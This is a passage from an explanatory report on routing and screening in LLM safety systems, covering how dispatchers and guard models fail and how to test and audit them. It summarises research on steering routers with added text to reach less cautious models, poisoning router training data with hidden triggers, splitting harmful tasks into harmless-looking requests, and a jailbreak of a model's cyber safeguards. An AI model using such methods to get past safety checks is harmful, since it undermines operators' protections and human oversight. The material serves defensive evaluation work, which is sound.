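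- If the service fails open, all 10 harmful messages skip the guard model. Normally only one would.
- If it refuses every message, it stops all 10 but also turns away 9,990 harmless ones.
- If it sends every message to the guard model, the guard receives 10,000 messages in 14 minutes instead of about 209, or 48 times its usual load.

Escalating every message would be the best choice if the guard model could handle the load, but an operator who uses a classifier to save money probably won't keep that much spare capacity. The operator would then have to delay messages, refuse them, or let them through. Refusal makes sense where a single miss could be catastrophic, as with requests about dangerous pathogens. For a router that only weighs difficulty against price, the safer default is the more robust model, though the operator pays more until the router recovers. Letting messages through is especially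 risky if an attacker can cause the failure, for instance by overloading the classifier.

A similar choice arises when the dispatcher works but its result is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave its cyber classifiers a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This resembles failing closed, because a doubtful request gets the stricter treatment. RouteGuard is closer to failing open, since it treats an input as safe if its router selects no expert.

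### Can someone steer a router on purpose?

Shafran and colleagues gave this problem a name in January 2025. They call the part of a system that decides which language models process an input its control plane. Control-plane integrity means that hostile inputs can't subvert those decisions. The operator first states a policy for how the system should use its models. For a router meant to save money, the policy might be

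requests sent to the strong model / all requests ≤ ε.

If a cost policy limits the share of requests sent to the strong model to ε = 0.5, an attack succeeds when it pushes more than half of them there. Unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker may not care what the model answers. An operator could write a similar safety policy, such as allowing at most 1% of harmful inputs to skip the guard model. Shafran and colleagues tested only the cost policy and left to future work whether such attacks help harmful content evade checks.

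Researchers attacked the RouteLLM routers by adding the same short text to every query. When they could use the router's own scores to develop the text, it redirected at least 73% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model to the strong model. It redirected all of them in half of the 12 combinations of router and question type. No queries moved from the strong model to the weak one. Telling the router that a query was difficult worked badly by comparison, so a router's resistance to plain instructions is weak evidence that it is secure.

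An attacker who has access only to a different router can still succeed, but less reliably. With text tailored to each query, success rates in this setting ranged from 11% to 100%. Commercial routers also varied:

- On Unify, texts developed against the open routers moved 79–91% of the queries meant for the weak model and raised costs by a factor of about 1.7.
- On NotDiamond, they moved only 15–21%, but the service was already sending 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model.
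- On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 texts moved every query to a more expensive model, which raised costs more than eightfold, while the other 31 had no effect.

An attacker can also interfere while a router is being trained. If the training data come from public votes, someone could submit dishonest ratings that teach the router to choose a particular model whenever a hidden signal appears. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through poisoned training data and attacks on finished routers. Routers built on deep neural networks were the least robust kind. Against them, attacks through poisoned data succeeded up to 97.93% of the time, and attacks on finished routers up to 72.77%.

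Lin and colleagues found that training-free routers, which compare a new query with old ones, held up much better. This makes sense, since poisoning should be harder when there are no weights to train, but such routers are not reliably safe once in use. Shafran and colleagues attacked the method that Lin and colleagues give as the main example of a training-free router. When they could use its scores, they rerouted 90–100% of the queries it would have sent to the weak model.

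In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker less information. It could see only which model the target router chose for each of 120 queries, which cost $0.98 in total. The table shows the average share of queries that went to an expensive model, across six sets of questions. Tang and colleagues count a query as a success even if it would have gone to an expensive model without the attack, so the last column estimates how many of the other queries the attack moved there, assuming it moved none the other way.

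| Router | Before the attack | After the attack | Share of the remaining queries moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 40% | 89% | about 80% |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% | about 90% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% | about 65% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% | about 80% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% | about 20% |
| OpenRouter | 27% | 74% | about 65% |

On two sets of questions, the attack raised OpenRouter's cost per token by factors of 2.7 and 2.9. Against P2L, it did no better on average than a generic request for careful reasoning. Tang and colleagues also used text developed for OpenRouter to alter 50 questions to GPT-5. A language model picked the answers to the altered questions as better 64% of the time. This is consistent with rerouting, but the test can't confirm it because GPT-5's routing decisions weren't visible.

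### Does steering produce harmful answers?

Most of these attacks only raise someone's bill by pushing queries towards the stronger model, which was also the safer one in Kassem and colleagues' test. Someone who wants a harmful answer would usually need to push a request the other way, towards a model that refuses less. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study steering for safety reasons.

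Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the four RouteLLM routers in *RerouteGuard*. They used 50 harmful requests, each in plain form and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250 prompts. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. They set each router's threshold so that about half of the prompts went to each model. The table shows the most effective attack on each router.

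| Router | Harmful answers without steering | Strong-model prompts moved to the weak model | Harmful answers with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 92.4% | 73.4% |
| Similarity to past queries | 45.2% | 44.8% | 58.9% |
| BERT classifier | 45.2% | 23.4% | 52.4% |
| Based on Llama 3 8B | 40.4% | 35.8% | 50.8% |

If w is the share of prompts that go to the weak model, the expected rate of harmful answers is

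w × 76% + (1 − w) × 10.4%.

On the matrix factorisation router, steering raised w, the share of inputs sent to the weak model, to 96.2%. The formula then predicts a failure rate of 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The attack therefore seems to have worked by changing which model answered, without making either model much more compliant. If so, steering alone can't raise the failure rate much above 76%, the weak model's own rate.

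The routing itself may be a more serious problem than steering attacks. GPT-4o would have given harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts if it had handled all of them. When the matrix factorisation router sent half of them to Mixtral, this rose to 42.8% without any attack, an increase of 32 percentage points. The most effective steering attack added another 31 points.

The attacks were less reliable at steering requests to the weak model than to the strong one. Added text tends to make a request look more complex, and these routers send complex requests to the strong model. On the Llama-based router, two of the three attacks slightly reduced the number of harmful answers. But on the matrix factorisation router, an attacker with no access to the router could divert to the weak model 62.6% of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to the strong one.

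Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI, in which a small addition to a harmful request supposedly made GPT-5's router choose a less secure model. Outsiders couldn't observe the router's decisions, so it is hard to tell whether the router switched models or the same model responded differently to the new wording.

All four steering studies concern routers that choose which model answers an input. None measures how often added text can keep a harmful input from reaching a guard model. The rates above shouldn't be applied to safety cascades, because a classifier that screens for danger may be harder to mislead than a router that estimates difficulty, or it may fail in other ways.

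### When each request looks harmless

An attacker doesn't have to mislead the router if no single request deserves escalation. Trajectory Labs' testers got past Fable 5.1's safeguard by splitting the work into ordinary defensive or educational requests.

Evidence of bad intent can build up over a conversation although each request contains very little of it. Suppose that one session in about 10,000 is malicious, and that each request in it is three times as common in malicious sessions as in innocent ones. If the requests are otherwise independent, the odds that the session is malicious after k requests are

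(1 / 10,000) × 3^k.

After one request, the odds of harmful intent are 3 in 10,000, far too low to justify blocking anyone. After eight, they are about 0.66 to 1, a probability of roughly 40%. A dispatcher that scores each request separately never escalates, because it calculates odds of 3 in 10,000 each time.

Judging the whole conversation helps only if the requests are more common in malicious sessions. Someone defending a server may also ask how a flaw works and then how to fix it. If defenders and attackers ask the same things in the same order, the factor of 3 becomes 1, and a longer conversation provides no more evidence than a single request. An attacker can also spread the work over several conversations, accounts or AI services.

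The Trajectory Labs testers got little from this approach. Every attack that worked relied on a second, weaker model for its decisive steps, and Anthropic's dispatcher couldn't check that model. The tests therefore show a gap in judging requests one at a time, but not that anyone gained Fable's most dangerous abilities through it.

Single-request tests would not have found this gap. According to SC Media, one outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on the earlier Fable 5, and it complied with none of the single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks. That result is weak evidence of how it would handle a task that takes many turns.

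Some evidence suggests that more context helps. Anthropic's weapons safeguard had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attack query once its classifier evaluated the reply together with the conversation, though that change mainly addressed disguised questions and answers. The company's self-assessment method also uses many conversations at once, but only after the replies are sent.

### Can a filter detect steered requests?

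Shafran and colleagues first tried to detect altered queries by measuring perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For one router, this caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. When they made the added text look more natural, the same filter caught none. Combining votes from several routers didn't help either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all altered queries still reached the attacker's chosen model, because text that steered one router usually steered the others.

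Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a dedicated detector, RerouteGuard. It compares each new query with four normal ones and takes a majority vote on whether the query belongs with them. The comparison takes about 0.009 seconds. In their tests, it detected almost every steered query and reduced the attacks' success rate to zero.

RerouteGuard's false positive rate is less certain. The paper gives an average below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of 11,421 difficult but normal questions, the detector wrongly flagged about 4%. Even 2.5% is a lot for a filter that blocks what it flags. If 1,000 of a service's million daily requests were steered, a filter with perfect detection and a 2.5% false positive rate would block all 1,000, along with nearly 25,000 ordinary requests.

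The detector is also less secure against an attacker who knows how it works. Attackers who had full access to its internals and designed their text to evade it succeeded 26–32% of the time, while those who could see only its scores never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same three kinds of attack, so its performance on a new kind is unknown. They measured the drop in success rate only for attacks that push simple questions to the strong model, and didn't include the 250 harmful prompts. The study therefore doesn't show how well RerouteGuard prevents the attack that matters most for safety.

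How the system responds to a detected attack should depend on the attacker's goal. Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting flagged queries or sending them all to the weak model. Sending them to the weak model stops an attacker who wants to run up the operator's costs, but it helps one who wants a less cautious model. When a flagged query may be harmful, it is safer to apply the strictest checks, whichever model answers.

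### A minimum check on every route

A wrong routing decision does less damage if every route has some protection. Suppose an operator adds a guard model to both routes in Zhang and colleagues' test that blocks 90% of the harmful answers from either model. With the matrix factorisation router, the rate of harmful answers would fall from 42.8% to about 4.3% without steering, and from 73.4% to about 7.3% with it. Steering would still raise the rate, but by about 3 percentage points instead of 31.

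This calculation assumes that the guard works equally well on both routes, but none of the steering studies tested this setup. The closest evidence comes from systems built for other purposes. HiRoute adds a shared safety prompt to every request that its router classifies as risky, which raised Mistral's average safety from 69.8% to 93.2%. Checks that covered both of Fable 5.1's routes also stopped prompt injections that had succeeded on the fallback model.

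Checking every input adds to the cost that the router was supposed to reduce. A probe would add little, but a company that routes between other companies' models usually can't read their activations and would have to run a small external guard instead. The company could also require every model in the pool to pass the same safety tests, so that choosing a cheaper model doesn't make the answer much less safe.

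Anthropic uses protections that don't depend on a classifier's decision, including access controls and the model's own safety training. If a harmful request gets past the classifier, the model may still refuse it.

### Retraining after someone finds a bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was out of service for almost three weeks.

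Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, which is much easier to block than an unknown one. A classifier trained on examples of a bypass should recognise more examples of it, but the figure doesn't show how well the classifier recognises variations designed to evade it. Anthropic also said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

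The bypass was less serious than the response to it might suggest. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. The company considers this a jailbreak that reached into the safety margin but not the dangerous behaviour beyond it. With a wide margin, the first harmful requests to get through are likely to be the least harmful.

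Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for jailbreak reports. These measures cause no false positives until a report leads Anthropic to retrain a classifier.

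## How can a dispatcher be tested apart from the models behind it?

Retraining a classifier can make a dispatcher worse without changing the whole system's score. If the dispatcher misses a harmful request and the answering model refuses it anyway, an end-to-end test records a success. The operator may not notice the error until they replace the answering model.

### Two dispatchers with the same score

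Suppose an operator tests two dispatchers on the same 1,000 harmful requests. Both escalate 2% of ordinary traffic to the guard model, which blocks every harmful request it receives. Harmful requests that a dispatcher misses go straight to the answering model, which refuses some of them.

| | Dispatcher A | Dispatcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent to the guard model | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
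| Missed requests that the answering model refuses | 30 | 180 |
| Harmful answers | 20 | 20 |
| End-to-end safety score | 98% | 98% |
| Routing recall | 95% | 80% |

Dispatcher B mostly misses blunt requests, which the current answering model refuses on its own, so its extra misses don't lead to harmful answers. If the operator switches to an answering model that refuses half as many of the missed requests, the system gives 35 harmful answers with dispatcher A and 110 with dispatcher B.

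An end-to-end score can also lead engineers to fix the wrong component. If the number of harmful answers rises after such a switch, they may retrain a dispatcher whose decisions haven't changed.

### Comparing each decision with the best route

An operator can test the decisions themselves in four steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless inputs with known labels.
2. Run every input down every route, and record the harm, the usefulness and the cost.
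3. Mark the best route for each input. These choices make up the oracle router.
4. Run the dispatcher on the same inputs and compare its choices with the oracle's.

Running every input through every route roughly doubles the work of a test when there are two routes, and becomes a large project when there are many. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 models with 12 reply-length limits, giving 144 routes. Running all of them on 41,622 queries produced about 6 million responses. But the operator has to do this only once per set of models. *RouterBench* (2024) stores the models' answers with their scores, so researchers can test a new router without rerunning the models. *LLMRouter* (2026), a toolkit for building and testing routers, gives every router the same queries, models and metrics, so that differences in the results come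 from the routing.

The most important measure for safety is routing recall at a fixed escalation rate. A dispatcher that escalates everything has 100% recall, so recall means little without the escalation rate. To compare dispatchers, the operator sets each one's threshold so that all of them escalate the same share of inputs, then measures recall. The escalation rate should be measured on ordinary traffic, because a test set usually contains a much larger share of harmful inputs than a real service receives.

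Another measure is regret, which is how much worse the dispatcher's choices turn out than the oracle's:

regret = average of (loss on the chosen route − loss on the best route).

If a harmful answer counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, both dispatchers in the table have a regret of 0.02 on the harmful requests. After the answering model is changed, regret rises to 0.035 for dispatcher A and 0.11 for dispatcher B. Regret measures the loss that routing errors cause with the current models, and routing recall shows how much the system depends on those models to make up for the errors.

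The same decision can be an error under one measure and correct under the other. If the operator also counts the cost of running the guard model, the oracle won't escalate requests that the answering model would refuse anyway, so Dispatcher B's 180 harmless misses count as correct decisions. That is reasonable if the answering model never changes, but a safety test should also report routing recall.

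### How close to the oracle can a dispatcher get?

A dispatcher can't be expected to reach zero regret, because it has to choose a route before it has any results, while the oracle chooses using the results of every route. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly, exactly one of them is right each time, and nothing in the question shows which. The oracle would score 100%, but no dispatcher could score more than 50% on average.

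In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) distinguish the gain an oracle could make, the gain the information in the prompt allows, and the gain a trained router achieves. They tested eight small models on four sets of ordinary questions, in subjects such as science and maths. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, and the best router that used only the prompt recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap. The rest may be out of reach, but a better router might recover more of it, since one router's failure to find a pattern in the prompt doesn't prove that there is none.

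*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 21 routing methods reached similar accuracy on five benchmarks, all far below the oracle. Larger encoders and more training data helped only a little. The paper suggests giving routers evidence from a first attempt at the task, such as part of an answer. A probe on the answering model is one way to get such evidence with little compute.

A dispatcher should also beat the best fixed policy, such as sending every request to one model. The operator has to choose that policy without using the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how much this can matter. They took 393 harmful requests and the responses of 44 models, and tested a router on categories of harm that they had left out of its training:

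| Policy | Requests that led to harmful output |
|---|---|
| Safest single model, chosen with hindsight for each test group | 0% |
| Router | 8.2% |
| Single model that was safest on the training data | 11.3% |

The router looks helpful compared with the honest baseline but useless compared with the hindsight baseline. Its decisions show that it never distinguished between requests within a test group. In three of the five groups, it sent every request to the same model as the honest baseline, and in the other two, it sent every request to one other model. Its whole gain over the honest baseline came from choosing a better single model in those two groups, which an end-to-end score can't show.

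The gap between the two baselines was much smaller on the other six safety datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined. It was also small when the test requests came from the same categories as the training data. They recommend that testers state which groups they held out, freeze the baseline before the test, and publish the result for every request on every route.

### Which failures does an average hide?

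A dispatcher can have a good overall score and still fail on one subject, one language or very long inputs. Zhang and colleagues' results give a clear example. They measure how much of the distance between random choice and the oracle a router covers, averaged over a range of costs:

oracle gap recovery = 100 × (router − random) / (oracle − random).

A router scores 0 if it does no better than random choice and 100 if it matches the oracle. The table shows results for R2-Router, the strongest existing router in the test, and for the paper's own SCRouter, which predicts safety and usefulness separately.

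| Queries | R2-Router | SCRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, familiar sources | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| Safety, familiar sources | 39.1 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary, new sources | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Safety, new sources | 0.3 | 47.3 |

On new sources, R2-Router's choices on safety queries were no better than chance, although its overall score of 15.6 suggests a weak but useful router. SCRouter did much better, but its performance also fell on new sources. It depends on a small classifier to pick out safety queries, and this classifier recognised 99.6% of them from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones. SCRouter therefore handled about a quarter of the unfamiliar safety queries as ordinary questions.

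In Bhatti and Vaddina's data, the router ranked requests by risk with a score of 0.86 when the test requests came from familiar categories and 0.65 when they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random split between training and test data would have hidden this drop. The lower score is the better guide to how a dispatcher will handle a new kind of attack.

Rare cases need separate figures for the same reason. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 410 questions that at most three of 20 models answered correctly. Two of the leading routers led to a correct answer on only 24.6% and 23.2% of them. These questions made up 12% of the test, while harmful requests make up a far smaller share of ordinary traffic.

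Input length can matter more than subject. If 95% of the attacks in Google DeepMind's tests had been short and 5% hidden in long prompts, the averaging probe's overall miss rate would have been about 18%, and a tester who saw only that figure could not tell that the probe failed almost completely on long prompts.

Routing studies rarely report results by language, and Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, found no such results in several well-known router benchmarks. Lee ran 14 models on 294 ordinary questions in Korean, English and Hindi. Routing could improve on the best single model for 29 of them. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task captured 21 of the 29, and adding language to the table captured two more. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so these figures are probably too favourable. Still, such a table is a good minimum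 standard, since a learned dispatcher that can't beat it isn't worth its extra complexity.

A test with few examples per group gives weak evidence about each group. Lee's test had only 14 questions for each combination of task and language. If a dispatcher made no errors on 14 harmful inputs in Hindi, its true miss rate could still be as high as 19%, using a 95% confidence limit. To show that the miss rate in a language is below 1%, an operator needs the dispatcher to catch every one of about 300 harmful examples in that language.

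### How many misses can an audit find?

A labelled test set contains only the kinds of harm its makers thought to include. To find other kinds, an operator can audit live traffic that the dispatcher didn't escalate. This is difficult because harmful inputs are rare in that traffic.

In the earlier example of a service with a million inputs, the screen leaves 979,907 unescalated, including 5 of the 100 harmful ones. If reviewers check a random sample of 3,000, they can expect to find

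3,000 × 5 / 979,907 ≈ 0.015 misses.

About 98.5% of such audits would find no misses. If an audit of n inputs finds none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n for large n. For 3,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.1%, or roughly 980 missed inputs in the full set from which they were drawn.

This limit is very loose. If the screen had missed 980 harmful inputs and escalated 95, its routing recall would be 9%. The audit therefore can't distinguish a screen with 95% recall from one with 9%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five misses, reviewers would have to check about 440,000 inputs, or 45% of the unescalated traffic.

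The same arithmetic applies to other tests that find no failures. Bhatti and Vaddina tested four restrictions on an AI agent's actions and found no successful attacks in 130 runs under each. Only 10 runs were informative once they matched the runs on model, attack and settings. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 30.8%.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on inputs that almost reached the threshold. Suppose that four of the five misses are among the 20,000 unescalated inputs with the highest scores, and the fifth is somewhere in the other 959,907. The operator divides the 3,000 reviews as follows:

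| Group | Inputs | Reviews | Chance of selection | Misses present | Misses expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All others | 959,907 | 1,000 | about 1 in 960 | 1 | 0.001 |

Each audit now finds 0.4 misses on average, about 26 times as many as the random sample. If traffic stays similar, a month of daily audits would find about 12 misses.

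The operator can't simply scale up the raw count, because the sample contains far too many inputs from just below the threshold. Each miss has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum, over the misses found, of 1 / (chance of selection).

A miss from just below the threshold therefore counts as 10, and one from the other group as about 960. The estimate is right on average because the four misses just below the threshold contribute 4 × 1/10 × 10 = 4, and the fifth contributes 1/960 × 960 = 1. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it works only if every unescalated input has some chance of selection. If reviewers checked only the group just below the threshold, the fifth miss would never appear in the estimate, however long the audits went on.

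Any single day's estimate is still very rough, usually 0 or 10 and occasionally close to 1,000. Its standard deviation is about 32 misses, compared with 40 for the random sample, and nearly all of that spread comes from the one miss with a low score. If all five misses were just below the threshold, the standard deviation would fall to about 7. Sampling by score therefore helps most when the harmful inputs that the dispatcher misses score just below the threshold, and least when they score far below it.

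Concentrating reviews on high scores also weakens the upper limit on misses. If 1,000 reviews of the larger group find no misses, that group could still contain about 2,900, more than the 980 that the simple random sample allowed overall. An operator who wants examples for retraining should concentrate on high scores, while one who wants a guarantee should spread the reviews more evenly.

The guard model could check more inputs than people can. But in 100,000 randomly chosen unescalated inputs, it would catch on average about 0.5 harmful inputs that the dispatcher had missed, and it would wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, which people would then have to sort. It would also overlook any harm it can't recognise.

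### Turning off the fallback

A fallback model makes a dispatcher harder to judge, because the fallback's answers count towards the system's score. For the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic therefore ran its cyber evaluations in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to Opus 4.8. Any progress then had to come from Fable's answers to requests that the classifiers let through. Anthropic reported that the classifiers prevented Fable from making any progress.

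This shows that the classifiers interrupted the attacks, but not that they caught every request. Suppose a task takes 20 requests, a single block ends it, and the classifier flags each request independently with 20% probability. It would still stop the task about 99% of the time. To measure routing recall, the operator has to check whether each request was flagged, including requests that would have come after the first block.

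The evaluations also didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they measure performance only against attackers who don't try to. A block rate doesn't measure false positives. A classifier that blocked everything would get the same perfect result, so the operator needs to run harmless tasks in the same mode. A run with the classifiers off is also useful because it shows which tasks the model could have completed.

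### Sending the same inputs down both routes

A paired test like the one outlined above for Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 compares two models on the same inputs. It can also show whether the dispatcher picks the inputs that benefit from escalation. Bhatti and Vaddina use an identity that, for a dispatcher that normally uses one default route, amounts to

reduction in harm = share of inputs sent elsewhere × average reduction on those inputs.

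If the dispatcher sends 5% of inputs to a safer route, and the rate of harmful answers on them falls by 20 percentage points, the overall rate falls by 1 point. The operator should then run a random 5% of inputs through both routes. If the safer route also lowers the rate of harmful answers on those by 20 points, it accounts for the whole reduction, and the dispatcher's choices are no better than random selection.

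Each question needs repeated runs, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Lee ran all 14 models twice on all 294 questions with the same settings, including a temperature of 0, which is meant to minimise randomness. Even so, 5.37% of the results changed between right and wrong. With a single run, some inputs would be assigned the wrong "best route" by chance, so Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

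With agents, sending a request to delete files down both routes is safe only if each run has its own copy of the files. If the dispatcher switches models partway through a task, the tester also has to let the replacement model continue from that point. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that changing models changes the rest of the run, so splicing together recordings of two complete runs can give the wrong result.

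### Attacking only the dispatcher

A tester can reword harmful requests, record only where the dispatcher sends them, and measure how far routing recall drops at the same threshold. No answering model has to run, so the tester can try thousands of wordings with little compute. However, a rewording that changes the route may also make the request ineffective, so the tester should run the successful rewordings through the full system to see which ones still produce harmful answers.

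Random changes are a much weaker test than deliberate ones. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paraphrased queries, replaced words with synonyms and added typing errors, and measured how often each router still chose the same model. Many routers, including commercial ones, did badly, while RouteLLM ranked first. But Shafran and colleagues had already shown that adding specially designed text to queries redirected most of those that RouteLLM's routers would have sent to the weak model.

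A dispatcher can also be consistently wrong. One that never escalates an input always makes the same choice, so it would get a perfect consistency score but a routing recall of zero.

### Who decides which inputs are harmful?

All of these measures depend on correct labels, and the labels often come from another classifier. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful inputs, but that classifier labels only 800 of them harmful. The dispatcher escalates 760 of those 800, so its measured recall is 95%. If it escalates 60 of the other 200, its true recall is 82%. The test would also count those 60 correct escalations as false positives. Anthropic's figures for self-assessment have this limitation.

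Using several labellers helps, but they may make the same mistakes. In the test set for RouteGuard, Mo and colleagues had people decide the labels only for conversations on which three language models disagreed, so an error that all three models made would have stayed in the data. Zhang and colleagues dropped queries whose labels they couldn't settle. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes some of the borderline cases that are hardest for dispatchers.

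The choice of judge can greatly change a result. In Bhatti and Vaddina's comparison of 44 models, the gap between the hindsight baseline and the honest one was 11.3 percentage points when a response counted as harmful if either of two judges flagged it, but only 1.2 points with the GPT judge alone. A tester should therefore score the dispatcher under each judge separately and have people check a random sample that includes inputs on which all the judges agree.

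### When do the labels expire?

A label for the best route can become wrong even if the input and its harmfulness stay the same. Lee and colleagues trained SafeRoute on labels that depend on which of its two guard models judged each input correctly, so replacing either guard could change many of them. RouteGuard's labels depend only on which kinds of harm a conversation contains, so they stay valid when developers retrain an expert, as long as each expert still covers the same subjects. But they don't show whether the chosen expert can recognise the harm.

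For tasks that take an agent many steps, *TwinRouterBench* (2026) groups eleven models into four tiers of capability and labels each step with a tier instead of a model, so the labels remain usable when the set of models changes. A tier counts as good enough if any of its models can handle the step. Applying this rule to safety would be risky, because models of similar capability can differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. Sonnet 5, for instance, resisted prompt injection better than larger Claude models.

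*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) shows how to measure the damage from a change of models. The router chooses between models using written descriptions of them, so it can use a new model without retraining. The researchers replaced the three models that it had chosen most often and compared three arrangements:

| Router trained on | Models in use | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Old models | Old models | 59.3% |
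| Old models | New models | 54.0% |
| New models | New models | 60.6% |

The third row shows that the new models could do slightly better than the old ones with a suitable router, so the old router accounts for a loss of 6.6 points. Without that row, the new models might seem worse than the old ones. The old router chose the new models for 98% of queries, about as often as the retrained router did, but it evidently assigned some queries to the wrong ones. These figures measure answer quality, but an operator could run the same three-way test measuring routing recall and harmful answers whenever it replaces a guard model or a fallback.

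### Do public benchmarks score safety routing?

Most public router benchmarks don't. They measure whether a router finds a correct answer at a low price:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| *RouterBench*, 2024 | Quality and cost, from the stored answers of 11 models | No |
| *RouterArena*, 2025 | Accuracy, cost, cheapest correct choice, consistency and delay, on 8,400 queries | No |
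| *LLMRouterBench*, January 2026 | Accuracy, cost and distance from the oracle, with 33 models and 21 datasets | No |
| DSC, March 2026 | Choice of model for several types of query | Jailbreaks and privacy |
| *TwinRouterBench*, May 2026 | Lowest adequate tier for each step of an agent's task | No |
| SCRouterBench, October 2026 | Usefulness, safety and cost, on 144 routes | Nine types of safety query |

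Kassem and colleagues created DSC for the study that found RouteLLM's routers sending jailbreak attempts to the weaker model. DSC's set of harmful requests is small.

SCRouterBench, which Zhang and colleagues built to test SCRouter, is much larger and scores safety routing directly. Its results show why a router needs a separate safety score. Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model specialised in security, ranked first of 12 on safety but ninth on usefulness. Qwen3-Coder-30B was safest with a limit of 120 tokens, probably because a refusal is short, but most useful with about 4,000.

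Only about 37% of the safety queries in the main dataset are harmful requests, cyber risks or attempts to manipulate the model. The others test matters such as stereotypes, privacy and moral judgment. A router could improve its safety score without getting better at handling dangerous requests, so an operator should look at the results for each type of query.

SCRouterBench also covers only the choice of answering model and length limit. None of its 144 routes adds a guard model, blocks the request or sends it to a person, so it can't measure the routing recall of a safety cascade. All of its queries are single messages, so it leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation.

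An outsider can't easily fill these gaps with data from earlier studies. Bhatti and Vaddina found that published evaluations of safety routing, including those by Lee and colleagues and Kassem and colleagues, don't release the result for each query. Mo and colleagues' test set comes closest to what a safety cascade needs, because its labels show which harmful conversations should reach an expert. If Mo and colleagues published each router's choices, anyone could count how many of those conversations it sent to the null route.
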